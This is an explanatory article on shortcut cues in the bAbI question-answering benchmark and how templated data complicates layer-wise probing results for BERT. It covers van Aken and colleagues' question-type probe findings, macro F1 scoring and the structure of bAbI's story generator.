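# Shortcut cues in bAbI and other templated benchmarks, and what they do to probing results

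## bAbI, shortcut cues and layer-wise probes

bAbI is a collection of 20 question-answering tasks that researchers at Facebook AI Research published in 2015. Each item is a very short story about people who move around and handle objects, or about similarly simple facts, followed by a question whose answer is one word or a short list of words. A computer program writes the stories from templates, which are fixed sentence forms with slots, such as "[person] went to the [place]". Several neural network designs of the following years grew out of attempts to solve the tasks. Researchers have also used models trained on bAbI as subjects for probing, a way of measuring what information a network's internal vectors hold. The small stock of templates complicates both uses, because a network can sometimes find the answer from word patterns alone.

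### What bAbI was meant to test

In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) modelled the bAbI tasks on software testing, in which many small tests each check one function of a large program, so that a failure points to the faulty part. Each bAbI task likewise tests one skill. The first requires the reader to find a single relevant sentence among irrelevant ones. Others require chaining two or three sentences, counting, handling negation, resolving pronouns, deducing an animal's fears from its species, or finding a route between rooms. Earlier reading tests mixed many such skills in every question, and Weston and colleagues thought this made failures hard to interpret. They argued that a system that fails a bAbI task will probably fail real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning, but that a system that passes all 20 may still be far from reasoning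 in general.

The program that generates the stories works like a text adventure game. It tracks where every character and object is, applies simple rules (nobody can drop an object they do not hold) and turns the characters' actions into sentences. Because it tracks the state of the world at every step, it can also compute the correct answer to each question. The vocabulary has about 150 words, and a task typically has 4 actors, 6 locations and 3 objects. Weston and colleagues used 1,000 questions per task for training and another 1,000 for testing. They counted 95% accuracy as a pass, a threshold they called arbitrary.

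Their sample story for the second task, which requires two sentences to be combined, looks like this:

| Text | Role |
|---|---|
| John is in the playground. | supporting fact |
| John picked up the football. | supporting fact |
| Bob went to the kitchen. | irrelevant |
| Where is the football? | question |
| playground | answer |

A supporting fact is a sentence in the story that the reader needs to derive the answer. Here the reader needs two, one connecting the football with John and one connecting John with the playground. bAbI marks the supporting facts for every question, so researchers can check whether a model treats them differently from the other sentences.

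### Shortcut cues

A shortcut cue is a regularity in a dataset that predicts the answer without the reasoning the task was meant to require. For example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Because the network had learned the objects' positions and ignored their shapes, it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures that broke the arrangement.

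At least three rules fit those training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the right answer on in-distribution data, meaning test data made by the same process as the training data. Only out-of-distribution data, made by a different process, can separate them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore distinguish the opportunity for a shortcut, which lies in the data, from the rule a model ends up with. Similarly, reading through bAbI's templates can reveal opportunities for shortcuts, but showing that a particular model took them requires evidence about that model.

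Text datasets contain shortcuts, as image datasets do. Benjamin Heinzerling described a well-known case in *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient, 2019). Niven and Kao tested whether BERT, a language model from Google, could pick which of two statements makes an argument valid. It chose correctly 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They then removed the argument's claim and reason, leaving only the two statements, and BERT still reached 71%. Single words in the statements, such as "not", predicted the right choice. When Niven and Kao rebuilt the dataset so that these words no longer helped, BERT's accuracy fell to chance.

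Shortcut cues also affect newer models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that current large language models owe part of their performance to spurious correlations between a text's syntax and its subject domain. Shortcuts also remain a risk in generated benchmarks. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on synthetic causal problems raised accuracy dramatically, but nobody had checked whether the gain came from reasoning or from shortcuts.

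### How BERT turns text into hidden states

Much of the evidence about bAbI and probing concerns BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe in *BERT*. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a list of 30,000. For question answering, the question and the passage form one sequence with a separator between them. Each token's starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for the part of the input it belongs to (question or passage) and one for its position.

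These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller version of BERT and 24 in the larger. Each layer computes a new vector for each token from the vectors of all the tokens in the sequence, weighting some more than others. At the start, the vector for "football" reflects only the word and its place in the input, but a few layers up it can also carry information from "John picked up". A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, and it has 768 numbers in the smaller version and 1,024 in the larger. An output layer turns the final hidden states into an answer, for instance by scoring each word of the passage as a possible start or end of the answer.

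BERT acquires its general knowledge of language in pre-training. Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens in a large body of books and Wikipedia articles, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals. They also trained it to judge whether one passage followed another. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on one task, such as bAbI. It adds a small output layer and adjusts all the existing parameters, so the hidden states can change at every layer. The only training signal is the correct answer, so fine-tuning does nothing to protect information the task doesn't need, though it doesn't directly push the model to erase it.

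### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's hidden states. A question-type probe, for example, predicts whether a question asks for a place, a person, a number or some other kind of answer. The researcher freezes the model, so that its parameters no longer change, runs labelled questions through it and records the hidden states at one layer. The probe then learns to map these vectors to the labels, and the researcher scores it on questions held back from its training. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) gives the formula for the simplest kind, a linear probe:

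$$P(h_t^{(l)}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t^{(l)} + b)$$

Here $h_t^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $l$, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$.

Researchers keep probes small to measure how easily a property can be decoded from the vectors. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a larger probe may learn the task itself, in which case a high score reflects the probe's ability more than the content of the hidden states. For this reason, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses linear probes on current models, with a separate probe for each task and layer.

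Even a well-built probe can't show that a model uses the information the probe finds. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this to the model and the probe being trained separately. A good score therefore establishes a correlation between hidden states and a property, but the model may never use that property when it answers. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that when a linear probe scores poorly, the information may be missing, or it may be present in a form the probe cannot read. A drop in score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost the information.

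*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, a stricter design. The researcher marks one or two spans in a sentence, and the classifier receives only the vectors inside them. In the sentence "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", the marked spans might be "characters" and "they", and the probe has to decide whether both refer to the same people. Tenney and colleagues ran the same classifier on vectors without context as a baseline. If the probe does better with the model's vectors than with these, the model's vectors must contain information about the rest of the sentence. The restriction doesn't remove cues inside the span, such as the word "where" when the span is an entire question.

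### Reading the scores

Many probing studies report macro-averaged F1 instead of plain accuracy. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, sets out the calculation. For a class such as "place", precision $P_i$ is the share of the probe's "place" predictions that are correct, and recall $R_i$ is the share of the real place questions that the probe finds. The F1 score of the class combines the two, and the macro average is the plain mean over all $n$ classes:

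$$F1_i = \frac{2P_iR_i}{P_i+R_i}, \qquad \text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i F1_i$$

Macro F1 therefore gives every class the same weight, however rare, whereas accuracy gives every example the same weight. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a three-class example in which a classifier gets 80 of 100 examples right but has a macro F1 of 75.7%, mainly because it finds only half the members of a small class. A question-type probe's macro F1 may likewise drop because of a few rare types, so a drop does not necessarily mean that the model represents all the types less distinctly.

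Opitz shows that macro F1 still shifts when class frequencies change, which makes scores from different test sets hard to compare. Some papers also use the name "macro F1" for the F1 of the averaged precision and averaged recall. In the three-class case, this second formula gives about 77.1%, a small difference, but Opitz and Burst found in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) that the gap can be as large as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

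In layer-wise probing, researchers train a separate probe on each layer and plot the scores against the layer number to get a probing curve. Properties can peak at quite different depths. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed a 32-layer Llama model for features of a user's request. Probes for whether a request needs processing beyond a simple lookup did best at layer 7, and probes for whether it would change something in an outside system did best at layer 16. To study fine-tuning, researchers plot the curves for the pre-trained and fine-tuned models on the same axes. The distance between the curves at each layer is the change in how well the probes can decode the property there.

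### Where a dataset's structure enters

Belinkov writes a probe's score as $\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, D_O, D_P)$, where $g$ is the probe, $f$ is the model, $D_O$ is the dataset for the model's task, and $D_P$ is the dataset for the probe. The score depends on all four, so it never describes the model alone. The notation doesn't separate training from testing, though templates can affect the result at either stage.

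If every question in a fine-tuning dataset asked for a place, fine-tuning would not train the model to keep distinguishing "where" from "who". A probe for question type, trained and tested on ordinary, varied questions, might then score lower on this model than on the pre-trained one, even though the probe and its data were the same.

The probe's training data can produce the opposite error. If every place question in it begins with "where", the probe can score well by detecting that one word, so a high score is little evidence that the model understands what is being asked. Choo and colleagues guarded against a related problem in part of their training data. They wrote groups of requests on the same topic, one for each of their eight classes, so that the topic would not predict the label.

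bAbI's test questions come from the same generator as its training questions, so a high score on them cannot show whether a model reasoned or used a shortcut. The same caution applies to probes. On the main test set of Choo and colleagues, the probes for the Llama model classified all three features correctly for 94.02% of requests. To test how sensitive the probes were to surface cues, they also built a set of 220 requests with misleading wording. One request was for a number from a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests checking live inventory, but the number was in the request itself. On this set, the probes beat the best classifiers built on the wording or on general sentence vectors by about 20 percentage points or more, so surface cues do not account for everything the probes had picked up.

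Overlap between training and test items is another risk at this stage. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* avoids it by keeping all the hidden states from one chain of reasoning on the same side of the split, because these states are very similar. Two bAbI stories from the same template can be nearly as similar, differing only in a name or a room.

The word "static" has two senses here. *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2019) uses "static structure" to describe the small, unchanging stock of sentence and question forms in bAbI samples. A static benchmark is a dataset that its makers release once and nobody regenerates or varies afterwards. bAbI does not have to be static in this second sense, because Weston and colleagues published the generator and invited others to extend it, but running the generator unaltered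 produces new stories with the old structure. A fixed collection of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia articles, on the other hand, is a static benchmark with varied sentences.

Van Aken and colleagues used the phrase to explain why BERT became worse at distinguishing question types after fine-tuning on bAbI. When a probe finds less of some information in a model trained on templated data, the information may have been redundant, meaning that the task could be solved without it. A much stronger interpretation is that the model skips the reasoning the task was meant to require. If all the questions in the football story's task asked for places, a model could discard the question type and still have to work out that John has the football and is in the playground. Another model might discard the question type and pick "playground" from some pattern in the word order. A question-type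 probe could return the same low score for both models.

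## Probing trained models: BERT loses question-type information on bAbI

*How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (2019) reports the loss of question-type information in one paragraph, under the heading "Additional Findings". Van Aken and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether BERT answers questions in steps, as a person might, whether particular layers do particular steps, and what fine-tuning changes inside the model. Tenney and colleagues had probed BERT without fine-tuning it. Van Aken and colleagues also probed models fine-tuned on question answering, which made the bAbI result possible.

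### Models, datasets and scores

The comparison probes five models. Three are 12-layer BERT models: one without fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on SQuAD and one fine-tuned on bAbI. The other two are 24-layer BERT models, one without fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on HotpotQA. SQuAD has 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, each answered by a stretch of text in the article. HotpotQA has 112,000 questions that require combining information from several places. Its passages average 900 words, but BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so the researchers removed much of the irrelevant text.

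Van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2020) explained in *VisBERT*, their paper on a tool for visualising hidden states, that they needed the larger model for HotpotQA because the 12-layer version did not produce adequate results. The study therefore has no HotpotQA and bAbI models of the same size, which makes it hard to tell dataset effects from model effects.

bAbI needed special treatment. BERT usually answers SQuAD questions by span prediction, which means marking where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Some bAbI answers, such as "yes" or "two", never appear in the story. Van Aken and colleagues tried two solutions. In one, the model classifies the whole input, choosing from a fixed set of answers. In the other, it still predicts a span, but the researchers append all the possible answers to the end of the story so that there is always something to mark. They also trained some models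 on a single bAbI task and another on all 20 tasks together.

The table gives the scores on the question-answering tasks themselves. GPT-2 is an OpenAI language model, used here in its small version with 117 million parameters.

| Dataset | BERT | GPT-2 | Earlier baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | 93.4 | 99.9 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD | 87.9 | 74.9 | 77.2 |
| HotpotQA, supporting facts only | 80.4 | 64.6 | 66.0 |
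| HotpotQA, with distracting text | 56.8 | 54.0 | 66.0 |

Van Aken and colleagues give a bAbI baseline of 42.0 for the LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, that Weston and colleagues tested. Weston and colleagues' results table gives the LSTM an average of 49. The discrepancy matters little because BERT scores far above both figures.

BERT's accuracy differed greatly between tasks. Most of the errors in the model trained on all 20 tasks came from task 17, about the relative positions of coloured shapes, and task 19, about finding a route between rooms. If BERT's score of 93.4 is that model's plain average over the 20 tasks, its average accuracy on these two was below 67%, because its error rates add up to 132 percentage points and these two tasks account for more than half of that. Weston and colleagues' best model had also solved neither task, even with 10,000 training examples, and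 they thought that both called for a general search procedure.

GPT-2 got almost everything right, including these tasks. But the researchers left probing it for future work, so the study doesn't show whether the model that did best on bAbI also lost question-type information.

### The five probes

Three of the probes come from Tenney and colleagues, and van Aken and colleagues added the two that concern question answering directly.

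| Probe | What it predicts | Source of its examples |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | which of 18 categories a name belongs to, such as person or organisation | OntoNotes, a corpus of annotated text |
| Coreference | whether two expressions refer to the same thing | OntoNotes |
| Relations | how two marked words are related, for instance as cause and effect | SemEval 2010, English web text |
| Question type | what kind of answer a question asks for | factual questions from the TREC competition and other collections |
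| Supporting facts | whether a sentence helps to answer a given question | SQuAD, HotpotQA or bAbI |

For each layer, the researchers pooled the hidden states of the marked span into a single fixed-length vector and trained a two-layer network to predict the label from it. Tenney and colleagues had used a similar network, but they probed either the top layer or a learned mixture of all layers. All the probing curves in the 2019 study show macro F1.

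The supporting-fact probe uses separate examples for each dataset, so it tests the bAbI model on bAbI stories. (SQuAD does not mark supporting facts, so the researchers treated the sentence containing the answer as the supporting fact.) The question-type probe uses the same questions for every model, and none of them come from bAbI. The marked span is the entire question, and BERT receives no story with it.

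These questions come from *Learning Question Classifiers*, in which Li and Roth classified questions by the type of answer they call for, so that search systems could narrow down their candidates. If a question calls for a city, for example, the system can discard every candidate that isn't one. They sorted the questions into 6 broad classes (abbreviation, entity, description, human, location and numeric value) and divided these into 50 finer ones. In the copy hosted on Hugging Face, "Who invented Make-up?" is labeled as asking for an individual human, "Where is the highest point in Japan?" for a mountain and "What is a female rabbit called?" for an animal.

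Van Aken and colleagues describe the dataset as having "500 fine-grained types", which looks like a slip, because Li and Roth have 50 fine classes and 500 test questions. The 2019 paper also gives the vectors of the 12-layer BERT a length of 512, which *VisBERT* corrects to 768. Neither error affects the measurements. But the description leaves unclear whether the probe had to choose among the 6 broad classes or the 50 fine ones, and macro F1 can behave very differently in the two cases.

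### What the curves show

The SQuAD model scores above the untuned 12-layer model on question type from layer 5 onwards, but the bAbI model scores below the untuned one. Van Aken and colleagues write that the bAbI model "loses part of its ability" to tell question types apart, but don't say at which layers. They were surprised that the HotpotQA model does no better than the untuned 24-layer model. They suggest that the larger BERT learns to tell question types apart in pre-training, because both large models already do this well in fairly early layers.

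The HotpotQA result doesn't fit a simple contrast between natural and templated questions, because people wrote HotpotQA's questions too, yet fine-tuning on them brought no gain. The larger model may have had little room to improve, but checking this would require fine-tuning the same model on both datasets.

Fine-tuning barely changes the entity, coreference and relation scores of the 12-layer models. The large HotpotQA model also stays close to its untuned counterpart for most of its depth, but it loses entity and coreference information in the last layers. The supporting-fact scores of the SQuAD and bAbI models rise with depth, but the HotpotQA model never does well on this probe. In its first five layers, the probe always predicts the more common label, and its score still looks decent.

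Rising supporting-fact scores show that the bAbI model's upper layers distinguish supporting facts from other sentences. This is consistent with a model that chains facts together, but also at least partly consistent with one that finds the answer through a shortcut, because any successful rule has to pick out the answer word, which often appears in a supporting fact. The probe's scores on supporting facts that do not contain the answer would help separate these explanations.

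In *A Pairwise Probe for Understanding BERT Fine-Tuning on Machine Reading Comprehension*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2020) provide independent evidence for the gain on natural questions. They fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries paired with Wikipedia pages. Without training a probe, they measured whether the hidden state of the question word in "who", "when" and "where" questions was closer to that of the answer than to those of the other words in the paragraph. The fine-tuned and untuned models scored almost the same in the first five layers. Above that, the fine-tuned model did better, and the gap widened. For synonyms and abbreviations, fine-tuning made almost no difference at any layer.

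This method uses no classifier, so the gain cannot come from a badly trained probe. But the method may measure something slightly different from question type. A fine-tuned model is trained to find answers, so its representation of "when" may move towards the correct date because that date is the answer, whether or not the model represents that the question asks for a date. Cai and colleagues also had no model trained on bAbI, so their results support only the natural-question half of the contrast.

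Later summaries sometimes omit the bAbI results. The survey *Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022) says the 2019 study found that training for question answering improves question-type classification and the identification of supporting facts. However, question-type classification improved only in the SQuAD model.

### Four phases and the Emily story

Besides probing the hidden states, van Aken and colleagues plotted them. They took stories from the test sets, collected every token's vector at every layer and used principal component analysis to reduce the vectors to two dimensions. They treated closeness in the plots as a sign that tokens are related in meaning.

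Their bAbI example comes from task 15, on basic deduction. The story states that wolves are afraid of cats, sheep of wolves, mice of sheep, and cats of sheep. It also gives the species of four characters: Gertrude and Jessica are mice, and Emily and Winona are wolves. The question is "What is Emily afraid of?", and the answer is "cats". In the plots for this story, the researchers saw four phases:

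1. In the early layers, tokens group by topic. In the plot of the second layer, the names and animals form clusters, much as they would in older word vectors that ignore context.
2. In the middle layers, tokens group by their relations in this particular story. "Emily" appears in a cluster with "wolf", which also contains the plural "wolves".
3. Higher up, the tokens of the question move close to those of a supporting fact, here "Wolves are afraid of cats".
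4. In the last layers, most of these clusters dissolve, and the answer token "cats" separates from everything else.

The same sequence appeared for SQuAD and HotpotQA, and the entity, coreference and relation probes roughly match it. Entity information becomes available first, while coreference and relations peak in later layers. GPT-2 differed in its last layer. On the Emily story, that layer set apart the question, the relevant fact and the irrelevant sentence about sheep fearing wolves, but did not separate "cats" from the rest of its sentence.

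If the phases describe what BERT does, the second matters most for bAbI, because the task was meant to test the step of linking Emily to wolves. But the plots are weak evidence for these phases. Two dimensions retain only a small part of what 768 can hold, and the researchers chose principal component analysis over two other methods because it gave the most distinct clusters. They checked the clusters with a second method that works on the full vectors, but they set the number of clusters based on the plots. In the third phase, the question joins only the sentence about wolves and cats, and not the fact that Emily is a wolf, which the deduction also needs.

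Even if Emily and wolf reliably end up close together, the plots do not show that BERT uses this closeness to choose "cats". *VisBERT* suggests that users could investigate this by adding distracting facts to a story and checking whether the model still goes through the same stages, but it reports no results of such a test on bAbI.

### The explanation, and a tension with the example

Van Aken and colleagues attribute the drop in the bAbI model's question-type score to the static structure of the stories. They argue that a model can recognise the answer candidates from sentence structure and recurring word patterns, so it does not need the question type to find them. The question type would be more useful on SQuAD, where passages are full of names, dates and places, and knowing that a question asks for a date rules out most of them.

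They call this the "likely" cause but do not test it, for example by training a model on bAbI stories with more varied sentences to see whether the drop becomes smaller. They are less cautious in a figure caption, where they write that bAbI does not require the question type and that "the information is lost". A lower probe score alone does not establish either claim.

The explanation also seems to conflict with the paper's description of the Emily story as an example that "requires a logical reasoning step" and that simple word matching cannot solve. If word patterns are enough for bAbI, this story should not need reasoning.

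One way to reconcile the two statements is to take "answer candidates" literally. Every fear in the story has the form "[animals] are afraid of [animals]", so the last word of each such sentence is a candidate. A model can collect these candidates (cats, wolves and sheep) without encoding that the question asks for an animal. But no sentence contains both "Emily" and "afraid", so the model can't choose between them by matching the question against single sentences. It has to combine the fact that Emily is a wolf with the fact that wolves are afraid of cats. On this reading, the templates make the question type redundant, but the model still has to do the deduction.

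Neither the explanation nor the probe result shows that BERT uses word patterns to reach the answer without deduction. The explanation mentions the patterns replacing only the question type, which was never the hard part of the Emily story. BERT's accuracy suggests that it does more than list candidates, since most of its errors were in two other tasks. The LSTM of Weston and colleagues got only 21% on task 15.

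What counts as reasoning here is also debatable. A program would answer correctly if it looked up "Emily", found "wolf", looked up "wolves" and returned the last word of that sentence. Some would call these two word matches a deduction because they follow the chain of facts that the task intends, while others might call them a word pattern.

### What else could lower the score

**The probe's questions are unlike bAbI's.** They are about topics such as inventors, abbreviations and Japanese mountains, while the bAbI model was fine-tuned on stories with a very small vocabulary. SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia articles are much closer to the probe's. The SQuAD model's gain and the bAbI model's loss might therefore depend partly on how closely each training set resembles the probe's questions, not only on whether each task needs the question type.

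Two facts limit this objection. The researchers trained a new probe on each model's hidden states, so a probe could adapt if fine-tuning had merely rearranged the vectors. The entity, coreference and relation probes also use ordinary text that looks nothing like bAbI, yet their scores barely moved. Still, the objection has some force, because a question's wording reveals much about its type. Li and Roth trained a classifier on the words alone and allowed it up to five guesses per question. Its guesses included the correct broad class for 92% of the test questions and the correct fine class for 86%. *Multi-class Hierarchical Question Classification for Multiple Choice Science Exams* (2019) reports that a rule-based system reached 97.2% on the 50 fine classes by exploiting the regular syntax of the TREC questions. Later work raised similar doubts about other edge-probing data. If the question-type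 probe relied on such cues, its lower score could mean that the bAbI model's upper layers preserve less about words and phrasings that bAbI never uses.

Scores for each question type would help tell the two explanations apart. bAbI asks for places, people and numbers, but not for definitions, as in "What is a prism?" If the bAbI model's scores fell mainly on definitions and abbreviations, unfamiliar questions would be the better explanation. If they also fell on places and people, the redundancy explanation would fit better.

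**Fine-tuning may cause forgetting whether or not the sentences are templated.** Van Aken and colleagues write that fine-tuning forces a model to forget some information to fit a task. Their HotpotQA model lost entity and coreference information in its last layers after training on natural questions, so this kind of loss can occur without templates. *Explainable Information Retrieval* also cites layer-wise experiments in which models lost different amounts of factual knowledge depending on the task.

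The steady scores on the other language probes are evidence against wholesale forgetting in the bAbI model, but the model may still have forgotten selectively. Selective forgetting overlaps with the template explanation, because fine-tuning can overwrite information that a task does not need. The two explanations differ over whether the templates cause the loss. If training on a similarly narrow set of questions in varied, natural sentences produced the same drop, bAbI's fixed sentence forms would not be the cause.

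**Van Aken and colleagues do not specify which bAbI model they probed to produce the curve.** They write in one place that they put a classification output on the model for bAbI, and in another that they trained both classification and span models, on single tasks and on all 20. In *VisBERT*, they describe span prediction and leave out the bAbI tasks that it cannot solve, but this describes the later tool and may not apply to the 2019 curves. They published their code, so it may be possible to check.

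The choice could change what the result means. In the span version, the list of possible answers always comes at the end of the story, so a model could find the candidates by their position. Part of the pattern that makes the question type unnecessary would then come from the researchers' formatting rather than bAbI's templates. In BERT's usual classification set-up, the output layer uses only the final vector of a marker at the start of the input, so training affects the vectors of the question's words less directly. The number of tasks also matters, because distinguishing "where" from "who" would be of little use to a model trained only on task 15, whereas a model trained on all 20 tasks is given questions about places, people, numbers and reasons. A drop in question-type information would therefore be more striking in the second model.

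The size of the drop is uncertain because the probe results appear as curves, without a table of values or a range over repeated training runs. The bAbI curve lies below the untuned one, but readers cannot tell how much of the gap might come from chance differences in training.

Macro F1 adds to the problem if the probe used the 50 fine classes and the test set of Li and Roth. Of the 500 test questions, 123 ask for definitions, while 8 of the fine classes have no test questions and another 5 have only one each. If the scoring program counts an empty class as zero, even a perfect probe gets a macro F1 of only 84%. In a class with one question, a single mistake can take F1 from 100% to zero. One such mistake in each of the five classes would lower accuracy by 1 percentage point and macro F1 by 10 to 12 points.

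## Reading the generator: what bAbI's templates give away

Part of van Aken and colleagues' explanation is that bAbI's fixed structure makes the question type unnecessary. A reader can check this without a model by using the public generator and sample stories to work out which parts of the input a task's answers depend on.

### How the program makes a story

The generator starts with a small world of people, places and objects, and repeatedly picks an action that is possible in it. Weston and colleagues list commands for moving around and for getting, dropping, giving, storing and examining objects. An actor cannot take an object that somebody already has, or go to a place that is not connected to the current one. Each task uses only the commands it needs. Task 1 uses "go", and task 2 uses "go", "get" and "drop".

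The program then turns each command into a sentence. Slides from ICLR (2015), a machine learning conference, give one story in both forms:

| Command | English version |
|---|---|
| jason go kitchen | Jason went to the kitchen. |
| jason get milk | Jason picked up the milk. |
| jason go office | Jason travelled to the office. |
| jason drop milk | Jason left the milk there. |
| jason go bathroom | Jason went to the bathroom. |
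| where is milk? | Where is the milk now? (office) |
| where is jason? | Where is Jason? (bathroom) |

Most of the variety in wording comes from lists of synonyms. The command "get" becomes "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took", and "drop" becomes "dropped", "left", "discarded" or "put down". In some tasks the program also replaces a name with a pronoun or joins two names with "and".

According to the documentation for bAbI's public code, *bAbI tasks*, the program stores each fact as a clause with a truth value, an actor, an action and the action's arguments. A question combines a clause with a separate question type and a list of supporting sentences, so the clause for "John is in the garden" can produce either "Where is John?" or "Is John in the garden?" The clause already contains the answer, so the program doesn't have to extract it from the story. The program also tracks what a reader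 would know after each sentence and which sentence supplied that knowledge, which is how it identifies the supporting facts.

The public code is a rewrite of the program that produced the released dataset. It cannot reproduce the released stories exactly, although its developers report very similar results with it. A regularity in the code is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that the released data has the same regularity.

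### How little varies within a task

Each of the original tasks came from its own hard-coded script, so Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) built a more flexible generator in *Dyna-bAbI*. They describe a task by three sets: the events that can happen, the linguistic constructions that can express them, and the questions that can follow. Their summary of 12 of the 20 tasks shows how small these sets are. A dash means the task has only plain sentences, one per event.

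| Task | Events | Special constructions | Question | Average sentences | Average supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | move | – | where a person is | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | move, grab, drop | – | where an object is | 15.5 | 2 |
| 3 | move, grab, drop | – | where an object was | 51.9 | 3 |
| 5 | move, grab, drop, give | – | who gave or received what | 20.1 | 1 |
| 6 | move | – | yes or no | 6.3 | 1 |
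| 7 | move, grab, drop, give | – | how many objects | 8.7 | 2.3 |
| 8 | move, grab, drop | – | which objects | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| 9 | move | negation | yes or no | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | move | "either ... or" | yes or no | 6 | 1 |
| 11 | move | pronouns | where a person is | 6 | 2 |
| 12 | move | "and" | where a person is | 6 | 1 |
| 13 | move | "and", pronouns | where a person is | 6 | 2 |

In seven of these tasks, people only move around. Pronouns, negation and the other special constructions appear only in those seven, so a pronoun never refers to someone picking up an object. People give each other things in tasks 5 and 7, but no question in either task is about where someone is, so a model never has to work out that the giver and the receiver must be in the same place. Random simulation also tends to produce easy questions. Tamari and colleagues had to filter the new stories they generated because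 most of the questions would otherwise have been trivial, needing only one or two supporting facts.

These fixed combinations can create shortcut cues. In *Reasoning in Vector Space*, Lee, He and colleagues (2015) analysed the logic of all 20 tasks and found that bAbI's pronouns refer only to people in the sentence just before. In one of Weston and colleagues' samples for task 11, Daniel was in the kitchen, "then he went to the studio", and Sandra was in the office. A model could find Daniel by looking for the last sentence that names him and returning the place in the next sentence. It would answer "studio" without representing that "he" is Daniel. Task 11 averages exactly two supporting facts, so every answer seems to need one sentence with a name and one with a pronoun, which suggests that this rule works throughout the task.

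A model can answer some Task 4 questions without using word order, although Weston and colleagues designed the task so that order would matter. "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?", for example, contain the same words but have different answers. Lee and colleagues found that north–south and east–west relations never appear in the same story, and their samples each describe three places in a straight line. In one, the kitchen is west of the garden, the hallway is west of the kitchen, and the question is "What is the garden east of?" Only one sentence mentions the garden, so the answer must be the other place in that sentence, and a model can ignore "west" and "east". Word order matters in these stories only when the question is about the middle place.

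### Which types of question bAbI asks

The next table sorts the sample questions from all 20 bAbI tasks into Li and Roth's six broad classes of TREC questions. The question-type probe's data comes from those TREC questions.

| Broad class | Example from bAbI | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where is Mary? | 1–4, 11–14, part of 20 |
| Human | Who gave the cake to Fred? | part of 5 |
| Entity | What is Daniel holding? | 8, 15, 16, part of 5 |
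| Numeric value | How many objects is Daniel holding? | 7 |
| Description | Why did John go to the kitchen? | 19, part of 20 |
| Abbreviation | none | none |
| No counterpart | Is John in the playground? | 6, 9, 10, 17, 18 |

The placements of tasks 4 and 19 are debatable. Task 4 uses "what" questions, but the answers are names of places, and task 19 uses "how" questions about getting from one room to another, but the answers are lists of compass directions. A quarter of the tasks use yes/no questions, which have no class of their own in the TREC scheme, so the probe could not measure whether BERT recognised them.

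In 18 of the 20 tasks, all the sample questions belong in the same row of the table. Task 1, for example, contains only questions about where people are. A model trained only on this task has to distinguish questions about Mary from questions about John, but it never has to detect that a question asks for a place. The answer is always a place, so that information can't help the model choose between the kitchen and the garden.

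### Measuring what the question and the story contribute

Information theory offers an exact way to say how much each part of the input matters. Let $A$ be the answer, $Q$ the question and $P$ the passage, which in bAbI is the story. The entropy $H(A \mid P)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, for someone who has read the story but not the question. The contribution of each part is a conditional mutual information:

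$$I(A;Q \mid P) = H(A \mid P) - H(A \mid P,Q)$$

$$I(A;P \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid P,Q)$$

$I(A;Q \mid P)$ measures how much the question tells a reader about the answer once they have the story, and $I(A;P \mid Q)$ measures how much the story adds once they have the question. Apart from a few faulty items, the story and question together determine the answer in bAbI, so $H(A \mid P,Q)$ is practically zero. The first quantity is therefore approximately the uncertainty that remains given only the story, and the second is approximately the uncertainty that remains given only the question.

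In task 1, a guesser who has not seen the question can pick a random person from the story and return that person's latest location. If the story has mentioned $m$ people, the guess is right at least $1/m$ of the time, and more often if several people are in the same room. One task 1 story that Lee and colleagues reproduce puts Mary in the bathroom and John in the hallway before its first question, so this guess would be right half the time. With four people and six places, it is right at least 25% of the time, compared with about 17% for naming one of the six places at random. Guessing the most crowded room does better, succeeding about 46% of the time if each of the four people is equally likely to be in any room and the question is equally likely to be about any of them.

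Task 1 still requires both the story and the question. When the four people are in four different rooms, the story alone leaves $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of uncertainty about the answer. The question alone leaves $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits if all six rooms are equally likely.

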